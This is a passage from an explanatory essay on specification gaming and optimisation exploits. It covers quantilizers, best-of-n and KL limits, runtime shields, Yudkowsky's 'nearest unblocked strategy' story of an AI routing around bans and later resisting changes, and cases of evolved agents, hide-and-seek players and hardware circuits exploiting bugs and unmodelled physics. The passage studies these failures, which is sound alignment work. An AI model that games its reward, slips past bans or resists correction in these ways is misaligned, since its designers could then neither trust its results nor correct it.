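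Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* draws, has a similar limit. It can return an exploit only if one of the draws is an exploit, so the chance is at most *n* times the base rate. An output that the base distribution never produces remains impossible, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out. Nor can any individual output become more than *n* times as likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the relevant formula: if ranks are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the best of *n* draws has density *nx*<sup>*n*−1</sup> at rank *x*, which never exceeds *n*.

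Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 therefore have the same cap of 100. The quantilizer's average rank is slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution against the 99.0th for best-of-100. Raising *n* raises the cap, often with little gain on the proxy. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that best-of-*n* beats a single base draw on the proxy with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), while its shortfall in true quality can grow roughly with √*n* if the proxy has errors. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the win rate from 99.0% to 99.99%, but can make that shortfall about ten times as large.

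Designers often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This is the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the new distribution. Best-of-*n* has a divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for 100 draws. But a limit on the average does not cap how much more likely any single output can become. A method limited only to a divergence of 3.6 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to about 31%, while best-of-100 can raise it only to one in 10,000.

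Training methods usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence multiplied by a number β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, explains that the best distribution under this penalty multiplies each output's base probability by exp(proxy score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. An exploit's advantage therefore grows exponentially with its proxy score. If all ordinary outputs have the same proxy score, an exploit that starts as one output in a million will make up half of all outputs when its proxy score is about 14β higher than theirs.

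| Exploit's lead in proxy score | Probability of the exploit after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 14β | 55% |
| 20β | 99.8% |

If scores range only from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the lead cannot exceed 10β. Without a limit on scores, the lead has no such bound, which is why heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

*When to use quantilization* warns against picking the single action with the best combination of proxy score and base probability. An agent that does this may settle on an action that has a 1-in-1,000 chance under the base distribution and then take it every time.

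### Checking actions at run time

Sometimes the designer can describe the harm precisely enough for a program to check each action before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a program a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

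Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve to try to save energy, but it must not let the tank overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds.

The designer writes the safety rule in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of how the tank can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of those states.

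For the tank, the shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94, the tank could take in 6 litres over the next three seconds and reach its limit. An alarm based on the current level would not detect this, because 94 litres is a safe level. The algorithm also covers sequences of actions that the designer never thought of, as long as the model includes them. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then break the rule.

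A post-posed shield has to stay on after training. When it replaces an action, the agent can be punished for its original choice, but this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. The agent can instead credit its original choice with the reward that the replacement earned, but then it has no reason to avoid unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. If a pipe bursts and the tank starts losing 3 litres per second, which is outside the model, the shield may let the valve close at 4 litres, and the tank runs dry within two seconds. The construction counts any observed departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action from then on.

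Unmodelled affordances are departures of this kind. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that grasped a box even though its gripper was disabled, so a shield that only blocked the command to open the gripper would have failed. Similarly, making test files read-only works only if the agent has no other way to change the test results. A shield also does not stop exploits that obey the safety rule. If the tank's energy meter were faulty, the agent could learn to exploit the fault while keeping the water at a safe level.

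A more cautious model accounts for more unexpected conditions but rules out more useful behaviour. If the designer allowed for an inflow of up to 5 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve closed above 84 litres instead of 93. Researchers have also tried learning the model instead of writing it by hand, for example in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though such a shield can presumably be only as reliable as the learned model.

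### Banning options one by one

The most obvious response to an exploit is to ban it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this tends to fail, because the next-best option is often something very similar that the ban just misses. (Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment.)

His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so it moves on to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it considers inventing a new one. Further patches lead it to build a machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to plan an advertising campaign for the drug. After another patch it goes back to taking out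 the rubbish, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to resist changes and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

Each ban works on the options the AI can think of at the time. Unintended exploits return when the effective search space grows, so good behaviour after the latest ban is weak evidence of how a more capable version of the same system will behave.

Yudkowsky lists three conditions for the problem. The system must search for whatever achieves its goal, so that it looks for another route when one is blocked. There must be too many similar routes to list reliably. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because one can check every other square and see that none is almost the same as the centre.

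He thinks the real world is nothing like that. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can neither search it for all the best strategies nor easily use its known rules to rule out particular outcomes. The abstract game of chess has fixed moves, but a player in a real room has many other options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing the opponent with sweets, drugging them, moving pieces while they look away, sabotaging the cameras, and using badly designed circuits as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than the abstract game of Go.

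Not every physical connection is a usable option. A pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational effect on the Moon, but according to Arbital, an AI probably couldn't do anything with it. The claim that almost all real domains are rich is an unproven judgement about how many usable options people overlook.

Banning a few exploits may achieve little, as the formula *e*/(*e* + *c*) shows, although one ban is enough if there is only one exploit. In the earlier example with 60 exploits and 3 intended solutions, a search that stopped at the first passing candidate returned an exploit 95% of the time. Banning 30 of the exploits lowers this only to 91%, and lowering it to 50% takes 57 bans. A maximiser is harder to fix, because it keeps returning exploits until the designer has banned every one that outscores the best intended solution.

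Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on the Arbital page that he broadly agreed, but he saw the argument as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. He thought reasonable people would mostly be exploring other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would also involve maximising over a rich space. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* lists, among the standard concerns, that even an AI with firm rules of conduct might go rogue in a way compatible with those rules if it has some long-term goals.

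Another response is to treat each ban as an example to generalise from. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that an AI learn the general point behind a ban instead of obeying it literally. If the AI generalises correctly, a ban on breaking one vase should protect other vases too. Yudkowsky doubts that human-labelled examples could cover all the ways an option might be bad.

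### Allowing options instead

Yudkowsky suggests listing what the AI may do and excluding everything else. Nobody then has to foresee the new drug or the advertising campaign, because neither is on the list. Similarly, a quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability under the base distribution, and it takes improbable actions only rarely, whether or not anyone has recognised them as dangerous.

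This makes the guarantee depend on what the designer trusts. Allowed actions can still combine in unexpected ways, as the Mario trick shows. And if 1% of the base distribution's actions are exploits, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may return only exploits.

These limits also restrict good ideas, which are often rare too. An allow-list excludes every solution that nobody thought to allow, and a quantilizer limits how often rare good ones are chosen. Suppose a human player would choose a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time. Lowering *q* to 0.0001 could let it play the move every time, but would also raise the maximum probability of a one-in-a-million disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

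## Exploits reported from simulated worlds

Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by asking digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors.

About half of the stories describe exploits of poor measures or bugs. The rest describe legitimate solutions that beat expectations, or digital organisms that came to resemble living ones.

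A search can exploit a simulator bug only if the search space is broad enough to include a candidate that triggers it.

### Errors in simulated physics

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 had bodies made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. The bodies and networks evolved together, so the search could vary the number, size and arrangement of the blocks as well as their movements.

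Sims wanted some of his creatures to swim. A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps, and his first version used Euler's method, the simplest way to do this. It treats speeds and forces as constant within each step, which works well for slow movement and badly for fast movement. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the total energy by

1 + (*ωh*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *ω* is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. The correct factor is 1. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once every six seconds or so gains 0.01% per step, while one that bounces eight times a second gains 25%.

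Some creatures in Sims's simulator evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the surplus energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. They could do this because the search was free to make parts small and move them fast. Sims corrected the simulator, and the published version uses a more accurate method that also adjusts its step length to the estimated error.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a flaw in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. This exploit depended on evolution being free to change the shape of the body, because a creature needs the right corners in the right places to hit itself like this. After Sims patched the code, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. A video on his page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes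 outtakes of such exploits. Later researchers rebuilt his system with off-the-shelf physics engines, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes deficiencies in those engines too.

Nick Cheney and colleagues deliberately widened the search space by building soft robots out of many small cells, some acting as muscle and others as support. *Unshackling evolution*, their paper, suggests that evolved creatures had not become obviously more complex since Sims's work partly because nearly all of them were made of rigid pieces.

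To save computing time, one simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in a robot. It treated large robots as less stable, so it used short steps for them and long steps for small robots. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their time steps were so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upward, which added energy and made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

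A rough calculation shows why long time steps yield so much energy. A cell moving down at one metre per second sinks up to a millimetre into the ground in a step of a thousandth of a second, and up to a centimetre in a step of a hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return a hundred times the energy.

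Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, adjusted the calculation of the time step and raised the minimum size of a robot. Because they kept the soft materials instead of going back to rigid blocks, the same system was able to produce a crawl like an inchworm's, with opposing groups of muscles, and a gallop on long legs stiffened by bone-like cells.

The robots in NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The wiggle was made of ordinary movements, so the developers had no "climb" action to remove. They closed the loophole instead, and the robots went back to walking around the walls.

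In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. He wanted many versions of the controller, hoping they would fail in different situations, and eventually tested eighty programs on 10,000 cases (Feldt, 1998).

He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. Their scores came from numerical overflow. A computer stores numbers in limited space, and one that is too large can wrap around to zero, as a car's odometer does. These controllers produced a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, and so registered no strain on the plane, the cable or the pilot. They could trigger this error because they could produce forces far beyond the range the calculation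 could handle. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, since the simulator went wrong only under extreme conditions.

The episode led Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, to propose evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effect different requirements have. A search that keeps finding flaws in a simulator is a nuisance when designing brakes but useful when testing software.

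### Distant moves and endless points

A search can also exploit software that simulates no physics at all. In 1997 an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, so that it could name a very wide range of squares. (An exponential unit turns an input of 14 into an output of about 1.2 million.)

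The network evolved to open the game with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If a program stores the board as a square grid with one byte per square, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically requires about a terabyte of memory.

The bug was in the other students' programs, but the output encoding made it possible to trigger. An encoding limited to squares near the existing pieces would have prevented the crashes, probably without weakening play much, because distant moves are seldom useful in this game.

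Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried a decades-old evolutionary method on eight Atari games. The method found two exploits in Q\*bert, a game where the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies.

In one of them, the agent stops trying to finish the level. It waits for an enemy to come close and then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows it to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another, and repeats the cycle. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the trick to a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life. The two accounts conflict, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both papers.

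The difference affects how to fix the problem. If the agent earns back the lives it loses, the game is working as programmed, and the mistake is to treat points as a measure of good play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let each training episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the episode at the first death would have stopped the cycle, but only if the agent really does lose a life.

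The other exploit starts with a particular sequence of jumps that completes the first level. For reasons nobody has explained, the game then does not advance to the next level. The platforms blink, and the agent collects points by hopping around, apparently at random, until it reaches the time limit with nearly a million points. The best previous score was around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

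The scores from individual runs show how much luck was involved. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their method three times on Q\*bert with the same settings. After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, the three final agents averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. After one hour, no run had averaged more than 8,000. Even the top agent often failed to trigger the bug, ending 22 of its 30 test games with a low score.

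In Seaquest, by contrast, most runs settled on a much simpler strategy of diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, in which case the poorer algorithm's solution is closer to what the designer intended. The Q\*bert runs suggest that extra computing time can also lead to exploits that a shorter search would miss.

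### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of evolution to train agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could push themselves in any horizontal direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock objects in place. The arena contained boxes, ramps and walls, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

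The two teams trained against each other, so every new trick by one team gave the other a new problem. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. After another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last new strategy.

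In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, seekers began "box surfing" after a total of 380 million games. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter. This worked because an agent's movement action pushed it along whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding on to it could move both. The designers had intended agents to have each of the actions involved.

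Baker and colleagues left the flaw in place, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The agents found other flaws too, according to a list from the researchers repeated by Packt Hub, a technology news site. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when nothing penalised leaving the area, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly. The published version of the game therefore deducts 10 points from agents that stray too far outside an 18-metre square. OpenAI, which ran the project, wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

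Baker and colleagues tested the role of breadth more directly by training agents in less varied arenas. With randomly placed walls, play went through all six stages, up to box surfing and the defence against it. With varied teams but no walls, it stopped after four stages, at the locking of ramps. Three simpler versions reached only two stages, and in two of those the hiders just ran away with boxes as movable shields. The less varied arenas eliminated box surfing without any change to the reward or the actions available to the agents, but the simplest ones also eliminated the ramp use that Baker and colleagues had hoped to see. More training might have brought back some of the missing stages.

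The other experiment changed the scoring so that hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from seekers, who were frozen for the first half of the game. The hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in, rather than building a large fort around the food as Baker and colleagues had expected. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty meant to keep hiders away from the outer walls.

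| Penalty for hiders near the outer walls | Training samples before the trick appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the seekers could move | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

With the penalty in force throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers away with a long box. The penalty made the trick slower to learn and changed its details, but the trick appeared every time. (Whether it counts as an exploit is debatable, since it did protect the food.)

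### Which repairs held

Designers who catch an exploit can correct the simulator, change how it scores candidates, or narrow the search space. The reported cases include all three kinds of repair, with mixed results.

Correcting the simulator worked for Sims and the NERO team, but not for a group of physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find something like the buckyball, a hollow carbon molecule shaped like a football. William Punch supplied the evolutionary search, which scored arrangements using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point.

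Physicists collaborating with Punch's team asked why the team's genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics. The team asked in turn why the physics model did not cover this case. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found solutions with excellent scores that violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. The patch had removed only one bad option, as in Yudkowsky's story of the drug bans.

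Sims first scored walking by a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Creatures evolved that were tall and rigid and simply fell over, and some added a somersault to get farther. The physics was correct. A pole that topples moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims solved this problem by letting each creature settle before he began to score it. The creatures he later published shuffle, crawl and hop.

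Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. That mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a motionless tower scored well by being tall. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled over.

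Sims had avoided this problem by measuring the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, which a somersault barely raises. Krcah could also have limited the height of the body. Both of his exploits depended on a very tall body, so a limit should have weakened them whatever the scoring method.

Changing the test can be enough to remove an exploit. In an experiment on learning, simulated agents were supposed to find out which objects were safe to eat, but food and poison always alternated. Some networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last worked. The problem went away when the researchers randomised the order.

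The clearest case of narrowing the space is the larger minimum size for Cheney's soft robots. His team made two corrections to the simulator as well, so nobody can tell how much the size limit contributed. (People who used GenProg to repair programs also banned certain behaviours outright.)

| Case | Repair | What it changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Fixed the integration and collision code | Simulator | Movement that obeyed the physics |
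| NERO robots | Closed the wall-climbing loophole | Simulator | Robots walked around walls |
| Carbon structures | Patched the model of forces | Simulator | Another exploit |
| Sims's walkers | Let creatures settle first | Scoring | Active movement |
| Krcah's jumpers | Measured a different part of the body | Scoring | Another exploit |
| Food and poison | Randomised the order | Scoring | Problem solved |
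| Cheney's soft robots | Added damping, adjusted the time step, raised the minimum size | Simulator and space | No further exploit reported |

In this table, a repair "holds" if no new exploit turned up before the researchers moved on, so the proportion that held should not be read as a success rate.

Some exploits suggest an obvious restriction that no repair in the collection tests. For example, a search for lens designs found solutions that were better by a factor of two than those previously thought likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The design met every formal requirement and there was nothing to fix in the optics, but a limit on thickness would have ruled it out.

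### How far anecdotes go

The stories show that searches exploit simulators. They come from unrelated groups working on different problems, and many include enough detail to explain the exploit step by step. Videos of several are public.

These reports do not establish how often searches find unintended exploits. Nobody counted the searches that found none, and people with an amusing story are more likely to answer a call for anecdotes. The same 90 submissions could have come from a field in which one experiment in ten produces an exploit, or one in ten thousand.

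Ordinary papers tend to leave such episodes out. Lehman and colleagues say this is because surprise is subjective, the episodes usually have little to do with the question under study, and authors by convention report only their final, successful experiments. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

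Some reports include details that roughly indicate how easy the exploits were to find. Sims typically evolved 300 creatures at a time for up to 100 generations, or at most 30,000 creatures in a run. If his early runs were similar in size, the exploits he found must have been either fairly common in the search space or reachable through steadily rising scores. In the Atari experiments, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report finding bugs in one of eight games. This allows a rate to be calculated, but eight games are too few to generalize from.

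Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who did not foresee what now looks obvious, and they think those experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise.

Hindsight also makes restrictions look easier to choose than they were. A designer has to set limits before knowing which freedoms will cause trouble. It now seems obvious that the tic-tac-toe network should have had a smaller range of moves, or that the lenses needed a maximum thickness, but the student who built the network chose the wide range on purpose, as a clever way to cope with an infinite board.

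The stories also cannot show whether breadth or maximisation contributed more to the exploits. Every exploit depends on some freedom in the search space, so identifying that freedom afterwards does not prove that the space was too broad. Likewise, most of these searches maximised a single score, so most of the exploits would have arisen under maximisation whether or not it caused them.

Some of the exploits would probably have passed a pass/fail test run on the same flawed software. A forfeited tic-tac-toe match counts as a win, and a recorded force of zero would satisfy any limit on the strain that Feldt's brakes put on a plane. The million points in Q\*bert look more like a result of maximising the score, but a pass mark would have helped only if it was low. The other two runs averaged under 17,000 points, so the first agent to beat the old record of 24,000 might well have used the bug.

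## Circuits and robots that used effects nobody had modelled

An engineer can avoid simulator bugs, such as faulty collision code or numeric overflow, by testing every candidate on real hardware. But searches run this way have ended up relying on heat, stray electric fields and other equipment in the room.

### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment in which a genetic algorithm designed a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them with a simple logical function such as AND, and passes signals on. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Its settings take up 1,800 bits, so the search space contained 2<sup>1800</sup>,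 or about 10<sup>542</sup>, candidates.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by settling its output at a different voltage for each. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks during each cycle of the tone, but Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components. A cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not tell the tones apart.

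Digital designers also use a clock to make each part of a circuit wait until the voltages around it have settled at 0 or 1, so that small differences between components do not matter. Without a clock, the cells are analogue amplifiers whose voltages can take any value between 0 and 1. Thompson left out the clock because he wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could do.

The search started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop PC loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound (five of each tone, in random order) and measured the output voltage. The score was

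|*k*<sub>1</sub>*A* − *k*<sub>2</sub>*B*| / 10,

where *A* is the total of the readings for the 1 kHz bursts, *B* is the total for the 10 kHz bursts, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are calibration constants. The algorithm then copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from the higher-ranked ones, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and covered about 250,000 candidates.

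The two constants differ by only about 0.7%, but the difference prevented an exploit. With equal constants, a circuit that just connected its input to its output earned points, because the measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two tones. Evolution got stuck on these useless circuits until Thompson chose constants that gave them a score of zero.

He had also tried recording only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. Those attempts failed because evolution needed a measure that rewarded very small improvements.

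In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

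To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the hundred cells were necessary, and some of those had no path of wires to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit's timing may depend on parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in parts of a chip.

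The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones.

He then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. The circuit therefore depended on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on, but a little more evolution was enough to adapt it to a new location.

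Whether the tone detector counts as an exploit depends on who is judging it. Thompson wanted a circuit that used the chip's physics freely, and he got one. A manufacturer who needed the same design to work in thousands of devices would have rejected it. The score did not measure whether the design would work in other devices, because the evaluator tested circuits only in one corner of a single chip, in one room.

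### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell's experiment with oscillators, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002, produced a clearer case. An oscillator generates a regularly repeating signal, and designers usually set its timing with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator that used no capacitors. His apparatus, the Evolvable Motherboard, connected ten transistors through a matrix of electronic switches that a PC could set in any combination.

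Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub>/*f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant and *f* is the average frequency over 20 samples. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit earned only *a*. Layzell chose that limit so that hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz, could not pass for oscillation.

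Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he saw only weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input resistance that such a receiver needs. The 20 samples covered only two thousandths of a second, so the radio signals were steady enough to pass.

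Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up interference and had excluded the mains as a source, but not the computers in the room. A list of approved components would not have helped either, because the tracks and switches were part of the apparatus and nobody had thought they could act as an aerial.

A pass/fail test would have rejected the radios, because Layzell counted a run as successful only if its output reached at least 100 millivolts, and the radios produced only 10 to 50. But he could not have used that test to guide the search, because the early circuits would all have failed it equally. Evolution required a graded score, and that score also rewarded the radios.

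Other circuits relied on laboratory equipment in different ways. Some that Layzell had evolved earlier stopped working if he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because current was flowing to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They would start again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the PC set the switches in the original order, which suggests that the circuits needed a particular initial charge. Even in a typical working oscillator, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

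*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports a more ordinary measurement error on real FPGAs. The evolved circuits met their target frequency by aliasing, in which a fast signal looks slow because the instrument samples it too rarely. An instrument that takes 400 readings a second gets the same readings from a 500 Hz wave as from a 100 Hz one. Testing on real hardware does not protect against a faulty evaluator if the measuring instrument can be wrong. The circuits were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip.

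Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation could not have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulator decides in advance which effects it includes, so circuits evolved in a simulator without radio waves will never receive any. A simulator therefore restricts the search space, often usefully. Bird and Layzell nevertheless thought this restriction ruled out something important, because they wanted to know how evolution creates new senses. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in a comparable way, an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

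### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson proposed making circuits less fragile by testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and running on different supply voltages. Evolution would still be free to use unusual physical effects. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

Thompson and Layzell (2000) report an experiment along these lines in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe it in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a detailed student account in Portuguese. According to them, the experiment used the same tone-detection task and four chips that differed in temperature, power supply and other respects. Each candidate ran on all four chips, and only its worst score counted.

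Counting the worst score matters because an average can still favour a circuit that performs poorly on one chip. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.7, but the second has the higher worst score, 0.7 against 0.2.

The resulting circuit worked on all the chips and in all the conditions tried. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and cooling it to −50 °C did not affect it. This robustness came with a slower response. When the tone changed, the circuit needed several cycles to switch its output, although ideally half a cycle would have been enough.

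Silva and Floriano add that a standard circuit simulator reproduced the new circuit's behaviour without fine tuning, even with clean digital signals. Simulations had never reproduced the 1996 circuit. Although no rule limited which effects evolution could use, testing on several chips seems to have steered it towards effects that all the chips shared, and these were mostly ones that engineers already model.

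Thompson and Layzell provided a 6 MHz clock that each cell could use or ignore, but their experiment does not show whether a clock makes evolved circuits more robust. They also penalised flickering outputs and replaced the population of fifty with a single circuit that they mutated repeatedly. Because they changed so many things at once, we cannot credit the improvement to any one of them, though the varied chips are the most likely cause of most of it.

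In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) compared restricted and unrestricted evolution more directly by evolving a robot's hardware controller with and without orthodox design constraints, using the same conventional architecture both times. Without the constraints, evolution exploited capabilities of the hardware that the orthodox rules would have left unused. In related work, Thompson's wall-avoiding robot needed only 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), which he attributed partly to letting evolution control the timing.

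These results suggest that freedom from the usual design rules can save components, and that testing under varied conditions can make the resulting circuits reliable. But the evidence comes from a handful of circuits, mostly built by the same few people. The chip that Thompson used is no longer in production, but *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) offers an open-source platform for repeating this kind of experiment on other chips, and reports evolving two new analogue circuits on it.

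### Abilities that came back

Designers who restrict a search usually remove a component or an action. Two robot arms in the collection by Lehman and colleagues show why this may not have the effect they expect.

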